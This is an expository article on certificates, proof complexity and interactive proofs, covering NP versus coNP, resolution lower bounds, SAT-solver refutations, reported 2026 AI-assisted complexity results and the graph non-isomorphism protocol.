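# Problems without short certificates and what interactive proofs recover

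## Which answers come with short certificates

Computational complexity theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how much time, memory and communication it takes to solve a problem. Much of it concerns how a party with little computing power can check an answer to a hard question from an untrusted party with enormous computing power. For some questions, the weak party can quickly check the answer using a short written string, called a certificate. For other questions, nobody knows of a short string that would work, and most complexity theorists think that in general none exists. Since the 1980s, they have found ways to replace the certificate with a conversation. In an interactive proof, the weak party questions a single untrusted prover. In a debate, two provers defend opposite answers, an arrangement that AI researchers have proposed for overseeing AI systems.

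### Decision problems and polynomial time

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question with infinitely many possible inputs, such as "is this number a perfect square?" Each input is a string of symbols, and n is its length (for a number, how many digits it has). An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed k, it finishes within nᵏ + k steps on every input of length n. Stephen Cook's official statement of the P versus NP problem, printed in Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles's *The Millennium Prize Problems*, uses this definition. P is the class of decision problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. Recognising perfect squares is in P, because Newton's method approximates square roots quickly.

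Polynomial time is a useful cutoff because exponential-time methods become impractical even on small inputs. In their standard textbook *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak compare two ways of multiplying n-digit numbers. The school method takes at most 2n² single-digit operations, while repeated addition takes at least n·10ⁿ⁻¹. At eleven digits, a pocket calculator using the school method is faster than a supercomputer using repeated addition. They also describe a host who wants to invite as many of n acquaintances as possible, some of whom do not get along. The obvious method checks up to 2ⁿ guest lists, which would take a supercomputer a thousand years for 70 acquaintances. Polynomial time is a generous standard, since an algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps is useless even at n = 10. Cook defends it on the grounds that natural problems with polynomial-time algorithms nearly always have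 practical ones too.

### A yes that anyone can check

A Boolean formula combines variables, each either true or false, using "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Here is a small one:

F = (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z)

Each bracket is a clause, and F is true when every clause contains at least one true part. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies F, that is, makes it true. Setting x true, y false and z true satisfies F. The first clause holds because of x, the second because of z, and the third because y is false. Anyone who receives that assignment can confirm the answer "yes" without knowing where it came from. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments, but checking one takes little longer than reading the formula.

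The problem of deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment is SAT, and it is the model case for the class NP. A decision problem is in NP if there are a fixed k and a polynomial-time check R such that, for every input w,

the answer for w is yes ⟺ some string y of length at most |w|ᵏ passes the check R(w, y),

where |w| is the length of w. The arrow runs both ways, and both directions matter. Every yes-input has a certificate y, and no string whatsoever passes the check for a no-input, so a liar gains nothing by being clever. Everything in P is in NP as well, since the check can ignore y and simply solve the problem.

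The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives a more everyday example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog: find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. But a checker who is given 300 names has to look up only 44,850 pairs.

### A no that nobody knows how to certify

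Now add two clauses to F:

G = (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z)

No assignment satisfies G. One way to convince a sceptic is to go through all eight.

| x | y | z | a clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | ¬y ∨ ¬z |
| true | true | false | ¬y ∨ z |
| true | false | true | ¬x ∨ y |
| true | false | false | y ∨ z |
| false | true | true | ¬y ∨ ¬z |
| false | true | false | ¬y ∨ z |
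| false | false | true | x ∨ y |
| false | false | false | x ∨ y |

The table is a valid proof, but it has 2ⁿ rows, which is about 10³⁰ for a hundred variables. G has a shorter proof that needs only two cases instead of eight rows. If y is true, the third clause forces z to be false and the fifth forces it to be true. If y is false, the first clause forces x to be true and the fourth forces it to be false.

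Some unsatisfiable formulas have short refutations, but nobody has found a kind of evidence that is short for every unsatisfiable formula and that a polynomial-time checker can verify.

UNSAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment. It belongs to the class coNP, which is defined like NP but with short certificates for no-answers instead of yes-answers. If the answer is no, the formula has a satisfying assignment, and that assignment is the certificate.

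A problem in coNP can also have short certificates for its yes-answers. One example is deciding whether a number b has no divisor greater than 1 and smaller than a. With b = 91 and a = 8, the answer is no, and the divisor 7 proves it. With a = 7, the answer is yes, and the prime factorisation 91 = 7 × 13 proves it, since every divisor of 91 above 1 is a product of those primes. Cook cites this problem, which is as hard as factoring, as one with short certificates for both answers. Every attempt to find short certificates for the yes-answers of UNSAT has so far failed.

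### A formula as a game

SAT is a question about "there exists" (written ∃): F is satisfiable exactly when ∃x ∃y ∃z F is true. UNSAT is a question about "for all" (∀): G is unsatisfiable exactly when ∀x ∀y ∀z ¬G is true. Course slides from the University of Waterloo introduce the next problem by letting the two kinds of quantifier mix. TQBF is the problem of deciding whether a formula with any sequence of "for all" and "there exists" in front is true. An example is

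∃x ∀y ∃z F.

This is easiest to understand as a game between two players, E and A, who set the variables in the order of the quantifiers. E sets the variables marked ∃ and tries to make F true, while A sets those marked ∀ and tries to make it false. Lecture notes from UMass Amherst explain that the quantified formula is true exactly when E, who moves first here, has a winning strategy. E has one in this game, which starts by setting x to true to satisfy the clause x ∨ y. If E set x to false instead, A could set y to false and that clause would fail. After A picks y, E sets z to the opposite of y, which satisfies the other two clauses.

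The order of moves matters. Under ∃x ∃z ∀y F, player E has to choose z before seeing y. Player A then sets y equal to z, and either the second or the third clause of F fails, so the claim is false. East Carolina University's *PSPACE-Complete Problems* makes the same point with two variables.

A record of one game that E won doesn't prove that E, the first player, can always win, because A may have played badly. A full strategy has to contain a reply to everything A might do, and when n variables alternate between the players, A has about 2ⁿᐟ² possible sequences of moves. Sometimes a strategy compresses into a rule like "set z to the opposite of y", but the checker must still confirm that the rule wins against every sequence of moves by A, which is a "for all" claim of the same kind as UNSAT.

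TQBF can nevertheless be solved with little memory. An algorithm sets the first variable to true, works out the rest of the game, keeps the one-bit result, wipes its workspace and repeats with the variable set to false. It handles each later variable the same way. This takes around 2ⁿ steps, but at any moment the algorithm stores only the current values and a few bits of bookkeeping. PSPACE is the class of decision problems that some algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in n, with no limit on time.

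The same trick shows that NP lies inside PSPACE. An algorithm can check every possible certificate in turn using the same memory, since space, unlike time, can be reused, according to slides from the University of Washington. It answers yes if any certificate passes. For a problem in coNP, the algorithm searches for a certificate of "no" and answers no if it finds one and yes otherwise, so coNP lies inside PSPACE too.

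### Why UNSAT and TQBF stand for whole classes

A reduction from one problem to another is a polynomial-time translation of inputs that preserves the answer. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete. Richard Karp introduced the definition now in use, with translations of this kind, a year later. For any problem in NP with check R, and any input w, one can write down in polynomial time a formula that describes the run of R on w step by step, with variables in place of the unknown certificate. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some certificate passes. Since it is unsatisfiable exactly when no certificate passes, the same translation shows that UNSAT is coNP-complete. Short certificates for UNSAT would therefore give short certificates for every problem in coNP, because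 a certificate for the translated formula would also serve as one for the original input.

The construction for TQBF is neater still. A machine with s cells of memory has only about 2ᶜˢ possible configurations, for some constant c, so any computation that halts does so within that many steps. The machine gets from configuration a to configuration b in t steps exactly when there exists a midpoint m such that it gets from a to m in t/2 steps and from m to b in t/2 steps. Writing this out directly doubles the formula's length at every halving, which makes it exponentially long. A "for all" avoids the doubling: there exists an m such that, for both of the pairs (a, m) and (m, b), the machine gets from the first to the second in t/2 steps. The half-length claim now appears only once. Each halving adds a piece of length proportional to s, and there are about s halvings, so the whole formula has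 length of order s². In the game, E names a midpoint and A picks which half to dispute. Every problem in PSPACE therefore turns into a question about who wins such a game.

### Finding, checking and existing

In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, 855,597 units long. Anyone with the map data could check its length by adding up the legs. Researchers took another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine, to show that no shorter trip exists, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts. The claim that a trip this short exists is of the NP kind, with the trip as its certificate, while the claim that none is shorter is of the coNP kind.

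How hard it is to find a certificate, how hard it is to check one, and whether one exists are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Deciding whether a number is composite is in P, so a computer can do it quickly. Any divisor other than 1 and the number itself is a certificate, and checking it takes one division. But finding such a divisor is the factoring problem, for which no polynomial-time algorithm on an ordinary computer is publicly known. For SAT, a fast way to decide whether a satisfying assignment exists would also give a fast way to find one. With F, one would ask whether a satisfying assignment exists with x true (yes), then with y also true (yes), then with z also true (no), which gives the assignment with x and y true and z false.

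P versus NP concerns how hard it is to find a certificate. A prover with unlimited computing power can find any certificate that exists, so when a weak checker faces such a prover, the question is whether a short one exists.

### The conjecture NP ≠ coNP

The conjecture NP ≠ coNP is equivalent to the claim that, under any polynomial-time check that never accepts a satisfiable formula, some unsatisfiable formulas have no certificate of polynomial length. The two are equivalent because UNSAT, the problem of recognizing unsatisfiable formulas, is coNP-complete.

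NP ≠ coNP is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. An algorithm that decides a problem in polynomial time also decides the opposite problem, by swapping yes and no. If P equalled NP, NP would have the same symmetry and so equal coNP. NP ≠ coNP therefore implies P ≠ NP. The converse is open, because SAT might have no fast algorithm even if UNSAT has short certificates. PSPACE has the same symmetry, so NP ≠ coNP also implies that NP ≠ PSPACE and therefore that TQBF has no short certificates.

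None of this is proved. Nobody has even shown that P differs from PSPACE, although AI systems settled a great many open problems in the second half of 2026. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, and Fortnow judged in *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP any closer to a solution. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The result shows that circuits that can only add and multiply need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent of a matrix. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not carry over to P versus NP, because such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation and the proof supplies no technique for handling ordinary computation.

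Opinions differ on how long P versus NP will remain open. On December 3, 2026, Fortnow wrote that he expected no proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it two points when a stronger hypothesis about SAT was refuted, then raised it one point after VP ≠ VNP was proved. He declined to guess whether a proof of P ≠ NP was a day or a year away. Given this year's advances in mathematics, Fortnow's account of what present techniques lack is easier to accept than his timetable. A proof of NP ≠ coNP would also prove P ≠ NP, so NP ≠ coNP remains unproven too. A proof of NP = coNP would not necessarily settle P versus NP, but neither Fortnow nor Aaronson mentions one.

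The conjecture that NP ≠ coNP can also be stated in terms of proof length. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology, a formula true under every assignment. Cook notes in the volume by Carlson and colleagues that NP ≠ coNP exactly when no formal proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies. This version gives researchers something more definite to work on, because they can try to measure the length of the shortest proof in particular proof systems.

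## How long a proof of "no solution" has to be

A proof system for UNSAT is a procedure V that reads a formula φ and a string π and then accepts or rejects, in time polynomial in the length of the two together. For every φ it must satisfy

φ is unsatisfiable ⟺ V accepts (φ, π) for some string π.

A refutation of φ is a string that V accepts, and unlike a short certificate, it may have any length. The eight-row table for G is a refutation because a checker can go through it in time roughly proportional to its size. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow introduced the notion in 1979 in a slightly different form, which *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) restates. In their version, a proof system is a polynomial-time function whose outputs are exactly the tautologies, and a proof of a tautology is any string that the function maps to it. Negating the formula converts one version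 into the other.

Under this definition, NP equals coNP exactly when some proof system has a polynomial-length refutation for every unsatisfiable formula. Suppose V is such a system, with refutations no longer than |φ|ᵏ + k. Then V, with that cap on the length of π, is a polynomial-time check with short certificates, so UNSAT is in NP. Because UNSAT is coNP-complete, it follows that NP equals coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, then UNSAT has a polynomial-time check with short certificates, and that check is itself such a proof system.

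Researchers hoping to show that no such system exists have started with weak systems and worked upwards.

### Resolution

Resolution works only with clauses and has one rule: from A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x, derive A ∨ B. Any assignment that satisfies both premises satisfies the conclusion, because x is either false, in which case A holds, or true, in which case B holds. A refutation is a list of clauses that starts from those of the formula and ends with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. The formula G had the clauses x ∨ y, y ∨ z, ¬y ∨ ¬z, ¬x ∨ y and ¬y ∨ z, and three steps refute it:

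1. x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ y give y.
2. ¬y ∨ ¬z and ¬y ∨ z give ¬y.
3. y and ¬y give the empty clause.

Every unsatisfiable formula has a resolution refutation. We can build one by branching on the variables one after another and stopping each branch when its values make some clause false, which must happen on every branch because the formula is unsatisfiable. We then work from the leaves of this tree back to the root, and each branching becomes a resolution step on its variable or turns out to be unnecessary. With n variables, the tree has at most 2ⁿ leaves, so the refutation needs fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Some formulas have no resolution refutation that is much shorter.

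### Pigeons and random clauses

The pigeonhole formula encodes the false claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no sharing. Its variable x_{ih} means "pigeon i is in hole h". It has a clause x_{i1} ∨ … ∨ x_{in} for each pigeon i, and a clause ¬x_{ih} ∨ ¬x_{jh} for each hole h and each pair of pigeons i and j. With ten holes, it has 561 clauses. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution refutation of this formula contains at least cⁿ clauses, for some constant c > 1. The formula's length is only about n³, so its shortest resolution refutation grows faster than any polynomial in that length.

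Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi found a shorter proof in 1996. They consider only the assignments that put n of the pigeons into the holes, one each, and leave one pigeon outside. Under such an assignment, "pigeon i is not in hole h" is equivalent to "some other pigeon is in hole h", so we can rewrite every clause of the refutation without negations.

Some rewritten clause must then be very wide. Let the score of a clause C be the smallest number of pigeon clauses ("pigeon i has a hole") that together force C to be true under these assignments. The clauses of the original formula score 0 or 1. The empty clause scores n + 1, since any n of the pigeons can all have holes. A derived clause scores at most the sum of its two parents' scores, so some clause C has a score s between (n+1)/3 and 2(n+1)/3. Let W be a set of s pigeons whose clauses force C. For each pigeon i in W, some assignment leaves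 i without a hole and makes C false, since otherwise the clauses of the other s − 1 pigeons would be enough to force C. Now take a pigeon j that is not in W and give its hole h to i. Every pigeon in W now has a hole, so C becomes true. Only x_{ih} has changed from false to true, so C must contain x_{ih}. This holds for every pair of a pigeon i in W and a pigeon j outside it, so C contains s(n+1−s) different variables, which is at least 2(n+1)²/9.

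A clause is wide if it contains at least n²/10 variables. On average, a variable appears in about a tenth of the wide clauses, so some variable appears in at least that many. Assigning that variable's pigeon to its hole makes every wide clause containing the variable true. Those clauses drop out, and what remains refutes the pigeonhole formula with one pigeon and one hole fewer. If the refutation had fewer than 2^{n/20} wide clauses, repeating this step would remove them all while just over two thirds of the holes were still free. But any refutation of the smaller formula, with m holes, must contain a clause with about 2m²/9 variables, which is still wide. The original refutation therefore has at least 2^{n/20} wide clauses.

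Random formulas can be hard to refute too, not just very regular ones like the pigeonhole formulas. In a formula with n variables and 6n random clauses of three variables each, every clause rules out an eighth of all assignments, so on average 2ⁿ(7/8)⁶ⁿ assignments survive, or about 0.9ⁿ. Nearly all such formulas are therefore unsatisfiable. In 1988, Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that, with probability approaching 1, every resolution refutation of such a formula has at least (1+ε)ⁿ clauses for some ε > 0. The averaging argument can't replace a refutation because it doesn't prove that any particular formula is unsatisfiable.

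### One system at a time

Haken's theorem covers only resolution. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that a Frege system, which is ordinary textbook propositional logic with arbitrary Boolean formulas as its lines, can refute the pigeonhole formulas by counting, in polynomially many steps. The argument about wide clauses doesn't apply to Frege systems because their lines need not be clauses.

We also can't hope to check every proof system one by one, because the definition allows any polynomial-time verifier V. For example, V could accept every pigeonhole formula outright, or accept proofs in formal set theory that φ is unsatisfiable. If NP ≠ coNP, every system has hard formulas, but a formula that is hard for one system may be trivial for another. Random formulas are more promising candidates for being hard in every system, because they have no obvious structure to exploit.

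Exponential lower bounds are known for several proof systems stronger than resolution. One is cutting planes, whose lines are linear inequalities. *Self-Referential K-SAT and the Finite Analogue of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) proves that cutting planes needs exponentially many lines on formulas whose variables are grouped into clauses at random, and adds that the result does not extend to Frege. Bounded-depth Frege allows formulas as lines but limits how deeply "and" and "or" may nest. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) shows that formulas that negate (ab)c = a(bc) for binary numbers are hard for both resolution and bounded-depth Frege.

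Conneryd recounts in *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) that lower bounds for proofs have tended to follow lower bounds for circuits. In 1987 Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky proved bounds for bounded-depth circuits that can also count modulo a prime p, but the matching question for proofs in the system AC⁰[p]-Frege has been open ever since. The first real progress came in 2026, when Braun, with AI assistance, proved an exponential bound for resolution over parities, whose lines use "or" to combine equations such as "an odd number of these variables are true". Pang then connected the size of AC⁰[p]-Frege proofs to the degree of certain polynomial derivations. Conneryd used that connection to get a superpolynomial bound for random formulas at depth 2, with proofs that two OpenAI models mainly conceived. From depth 3 on, the method needs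 a degree extremely close to n/2, which nobody has shown for any formula of polynomial size. Conneryd also proved that these random formulas fall short of it.

| system | what a line may be | lower bound on refutations |
|---|---|---|
| resolution | a clause | exponential |
| cutting planes | a linear inequality | exponential |
| bounded-depth Frege | a formula with limited nesting | exponential |
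| resolution over parities | an "or" of parity equations | exponential |
| AC⁰[p]-Frege | limited nesting, plus counting modulo p | superpolynomial at depth 2 only |
| Frege | any Boolean formula | none above polynomial |

The most serious gap is in the last row. *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* (2026) lists superpolynomial lower bounds for Frege systems, the standard textbook form of propositional logic, among the field's major open problems. No one has ruled out that Frege systems have a polynomial-length refutation of every unsatisfiable formula, which would make NP equal to coNP. The known bounds are good evidence that weaker methods of reasoning fail, but belief in NP ≠ coNP rests more on the long failure to find any proof system with short refutations of every unsatisfiable formula.

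### Proofs from SAT solvers

The same question arises in practice with SAT solvers, programs that decide satisfiability and that companies use to check hardware and software. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) describes a certifying solver as one that outputs either a satisfying assignment or a refutation, so that users need not trust its code.

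The standard kind of solver guesses values for variables until some clause fails, works out which guesses caused the failure, and adds a new clause that forbids that combination. Each new clause can be derived by resolution steps, so a complete run on an unsatisfiable formula produces a resolution refutation. By Haken's bound, a solver that only learns clauses in this way therefore needs exponential time on the pigeonhole formulas, however well it is tuned. DRAT, the proof format now in common use, also allows a step to add a clause that does not follow from the earlier ones, provided a simple test confirms that it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. That makes DRAT about as strong as resolution with abbreviations for new formulas, which has short refutations of the pigeonhole formulas and no known superpolynomial lower bound.

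The best-known large example concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers with a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no triple has a single colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The colouring of the first 7,824 numbers is a certificate that takes up about a kilobyte. The formula for 7,825 has fewer than 20,000 clauses, but the DRAT proof that it is unsatisfiable came to almost 200 terabytes and took about two days to produce on 800 processor cores. The three also published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild the full proof.

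Heule's *Schur Number Five* (2018) proved that 160 is the largest n for which the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours without any a + b = c in a single colour. The proof that 161 is impossible takes up two petabytes, ten times the size of the earlier proof, and a formally verified program checked all of it. These sizes are only upper limits on how long a proof has to be, since much shorter proofs than the ones the solvers found may exist.

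### The October 2026 algorithms

If a deterministic algorithm finds in t steps that a formula has no satisfying assignment, a record of the run is a refutation of roughly length t, which a checker can confirm one step at a time. The running time of the best deterministic algorithm for SAT is therefore a rough upper bound on how long refutations have to be.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause contains at most three variables, and says that for some constant c > 0 no algorithm solves it in 2^{cn} steps on n variables. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI system had refuted it. For every fixed clause width k, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

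2^{O(n log log n / √log n)}.

Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments, and for an unsatisfiable formula the count is zero. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) says that Anthropic's counting theorem comes with a formal version in the proof checker Lean. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reported that OpenAI's comes with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary refutation, which John D. Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

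*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with an example that happens to use the first two clauses of F, x ∨ y and y ∨ z. Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. If a clause scores 1 when it holds and 0 when it fails, the product of the two scores, summed over all assignments, is 5. Because the clauses share y, one cannot count the satisfying assignments for each separately and multiply the counts. The method replaces y in the second clause with (1−T)y + Tz, where T is an adjustable number, and the total becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause mentions only z, so the formula splits into two independent parts and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. From that value and the slope, −2, one can follow the line back to T = 0 and recover 5. The full algorithm does this with many values of T and curves of high degree. Most of the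 difficulty lies in computing the slopes, which involve both parts again.

The saving is real but too small to make solver proofs shorter. For a formula with a million variables, log log n / √log n ≈ 0.97 (with logarithms to base 2), so the exponent would hardly shrink even if the hidden constant were 1, and the actual constants are far larger. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved the proved bound for general 3-SAT and estimated that it still overtakes the best earlier algorithms only beyond about 2^{8,600,000,000} variables. Dias and Lima found that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof for OpenAI's algorithm guarantees no gain over trying every assignment at any size that anyone could write down.

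For random formulas with three variables per clause, Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem shows that every resolution refutation is longer than (1+ε)ⁿ. A record of the new algorithms' runs has length 2^{o(n)}, where the exponent divided by n tends to zero, so for large enough n it is shorter than any resolution refutation. The record is still far from a short certificate, because a polynomial nᵏ is 2^{k log n}. A certificate of polynomial length would therefore need an exponent of order log n, and the new exponent is only a little below n.

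The October algorithms leave several conjectures open. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L, written as a list of clauses, in 2^{L^{1−ε}} steps for any fixed ε > 0. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* notes that the hypothesis excludes an exponent like s^{0.99}, where s counts variables plus clauses, but permits s / log s. The October algorithms do not contradict it because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of the formula's size. Brunner and colleagues proved that most lower bounds derived from ETH also follow from this older hypothesis, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. P versus NP and NP versus coNP also remain open.

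Even the Satisfiability Hypothesis would not settle whether short certificates exist, since it limits only how quickly an algorithm can decide a formula.

How much the failure of ETH should lower confidence in NP ≠ coNP is a matter of judgement. Hundreds of papers had relied on ETH. Ryan Williams of MIT, a long-standing sceptic, told AFP that the news felt like vindication (interview carried by The Standard). Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP by two points. A similar reduction looks about right for NP ≠ coNP, because nearly the whole gap between exponential and polynomial length remains.

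### Writing down a winning strategy

For TQBF, the natural evidence is a winning strategy for E, the player who wants the formula to be true. Suppose the formula has 100 variables and A and E take turns setting one each, with A going first. Writing down every reply takes 2 bits for E's first move, 4 for the second, and so on up to 2⁵⁰ for the last, for a total of 2⁵¹ − 2 bits, or about 280 terabytes.

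A better notation sometimes helps. Consider the game

∀y₁ … ∀yₖ ∃z (z is true exactly when an odd number of the yᵢ are true).

E's only winning strategy is to compute whether an odd number of the k variables yᵢ are true. Written as a table, this strategy has 2ᵏ rows. Written as an "or" of "and"s, it needs 2ᵏ⁻¹ terms, because every term must mention every yᵢ. If a term left one out, flipping that variable would change the right answer but not the term's value. A circuit with gates for "exactly one of these two is true" needs only k − 1 gates. The length of a strategy therefore depends on the notation, much as the length of a refutation depends on the proof system.

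Circuits are the most expressive of these notations, but even they probably don't suffice. Suppose that whenever the quantified formula is true, E has a winning strategy computed by a polynomial-size circuit. Then "E wins" would mean "there exists a circuit such that, for all moves by A, the circuit's replies make the formula true". This statement switches from ∃ to ∀ only once, however many times the original formula switched between them. Every problem in PSPACE would then reduce to a question with a single switch, which most complexity theorists think is impossible, though nobody has proved it. Even given a small circuit, the checker would have to solve an UNSAT problem to confirm that it always wins.

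## Questions with hidden coin tosses: proving that two graphs differ

A refutation or a winning strategy may be too long to write down, but a verifier may not need to see all of it. The verifier could question the prover about selected parts, choosing each question based on the answers so far. It runs in polynomial time and must decide whether to accept the prover's claim.

### Why the verifier needs coins

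Interaction adds nothing if the verifier V is deterministic, meaning that the input and the answers so far determine its next question. If the claim is true, some sequence of answers makes V accept, and the prover can write out the whole conversation in advance. Anyone can check this transcript by running V and confirming that it asks exactly these questions and accepts at the end. If the claim is false, no accepting transcript exists, because a cheating prover could use its answers to make V accept. The transcript is therefore a short certificate, so the problem was already in NP. Goldreich (2007) concludes in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* that there is no point in interacting with a party whose moves are easy to predict.

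A verifier that tosses coins is harder to predict. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, built their definition on this idea, which they had first presented in 1985. László Babai independently proposed a similar model the same year. An interactive proof for a decision problem consists of a polynomial-time verifier V with access to random coins that satisfies two conditions for every input w:

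- Completeness: if the answer for w is yes, some prover makes V accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the answer for w is no, every prover makes V accept with probability at most 1/3.

IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. The prover may have unlimited computing power, and it sees V's messages but not V's coin tosses. V doesn't have to trust the prover or know how it works. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, V only has to trust that its own coin tosses are random. Like the definition of NP, this one is asymmetric, because a prover that fails to establish a "yes" has not established a "no".

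### Shrinking the error

The numbers 2/3 and 1/3 are arbitrary, because repetition pushes the first towards 1 and the second towards 0. Suppose V runs the protocol m times with fresh coins and takes the majority outcome. A cheating prover may adapt its strategy from one run to the next, but its chance of success in each run is still at most 1/3, whatever happened before. To win the majority, it must beat that rate by at least 1/6. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the probability of this is at most e^{−m/18}. With 250 runs that is less than one in a million, and the same bound applies to the probability that V rejects an honest prover.

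In many protocols, an honest prover always succeeds, so V can reject at the first failure. If a cheating prover passes each run with probability at most 1/2, it passes all k runs with probability at most 2^{−k}. Goldreich's definition requires V to accept true statements with probability 1 and false ones with probability at most 1/2, instead of at least 2/3 and at most 1/3. Arora and Barak note that requiring honest provers to always succeed doesn't change the class IP, though this is hard to prove.

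Interactive proofs lose their advantage over NP, however, if the chance of accepting a false claim is zero. If V never accepts a false claim, whatever its coins, then a list of coin tosses with an accepting transcript is a certificate, because such a pair exists for every true claim and no false one.

### Which graph was it?

Arora and Barak introduce the best-known example with a taste test. Marla says that she can tell Coke from Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur tosses a coin to decide which drink goes in which of two unmarked cups. She then tastes both and names them. If she couldn't taste the difference, her chance of being right fifty times in a row would be one in 2⁵⁰.

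Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson apply the same test to graphs in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the vertices of one turns it into the other. Proving that two graphs are isomorphic is easy, since the renumbering is a certificate. One could prove that they aren't by listing all n! renumberings of the n vertices and showing that each fails, but that list is far too long. As of Rao's *Lecture 18* (2024), it was unknown whether non-isomorphism is in NP.

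Here are two graphs on the vertices 1 to 6, with each edge written as a pair of digits:

G₁: 12, 23, 34, 45, 56, 16 (a hexagon)

G₂: 12, 23, 13, 45, 56, 46 (two separate triangles)

Both have six edges, and every vertex has two neighbours. The prover claims that they are not isomorphic, and V tests the claim as follows:

1. V secretly tosses a coin to choose G₁ or G₂.
2. V picks one of the 720 renumberings of the vertices at random, applies it to the chosen graph, and sends the prover the resulting graph H, with its edges in numerical order.
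3. The prover says which graph H came from.
4. V accepts if the answer matches the coin.

Suppose the coin toss gives G₁ and the renumbering sends 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 to 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3. The prover receives the edges 14, 16, 25, 26, 34, 35. It follows them from vertex 1 through 4, 3, 5, 2 and 6, then back to 1. This walk visits all six vertices, so H is a hexagon and came from G₁. If V had chosen the triangles, the walk would have returned to its start after three steps. An honest prover therefore answers correctly every time.

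Suppose the claim is false because the second graph is another hexagon, with edges 13, 35, 25, 24, 46 and 16. There are 60 different ways to number a hexagon, and each arises from 12 of the 720 renumberings. V sends each of the 60 with probability 1/60, whichever graph it started from. H therefore contains no information about the coin, and even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. The prover passes one round with probability 1/2 and all twenty rounds with probability 1/1,048,576. V can also send all twenty graphs at once, each with its own coin and renumbering, so the protocol needs only two messages.

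V could have distinguished a hexagon from two triangles without help, by looking for a triangle. But the same protocol works for graphs with thousands of vertices and no obvious difference, and V still only has to toss coins, renumber vertices and compare answers.

The trick first appeared in number theory, where Goldwasser and colleagues used it to prove that a number y is not a square modulo x. V sends either a random square or a random square times y. That problem also has a short certificate, the factorisation of x, which the prover could have sent instead. Graph non-isomorphism was among the first problems with an interactive proof but no known short certificates.

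### Doing without secrecy

The graph protocol fails if the prover can see V's coin, because the prover could then repeat the result back to V, and V would accept any two graphs, even isomorphic ones. Babai named the verifier Arthur and the prover Merlin. In his model, Arthur's messages consist entirely of coin tosses, and Merlin sees every toss. Complexity theorists call such coins public and hidden ones private.

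In 1986 Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that public coins are nevertheless just as powerful as hidden ones. They replace the guessing game with a claim about the size of a set S. This set contains every pair (H, π) in which H is a renumbered copy of G₁ or G₂ and π is an automorphism of H, meaning a renumbering that leaves its list of edges unchanged. The hexagon has 60 copies with 12 automorphisms each, which makes 720 pairs. The two triangles have only 10 copies, but each has 72 automorphisms, so they also contribute 720. In general, a graph with n vertices contributes n! pairs. S therefore has 2·n! elements if G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic, but only n! if they are, because their copies then coincide.

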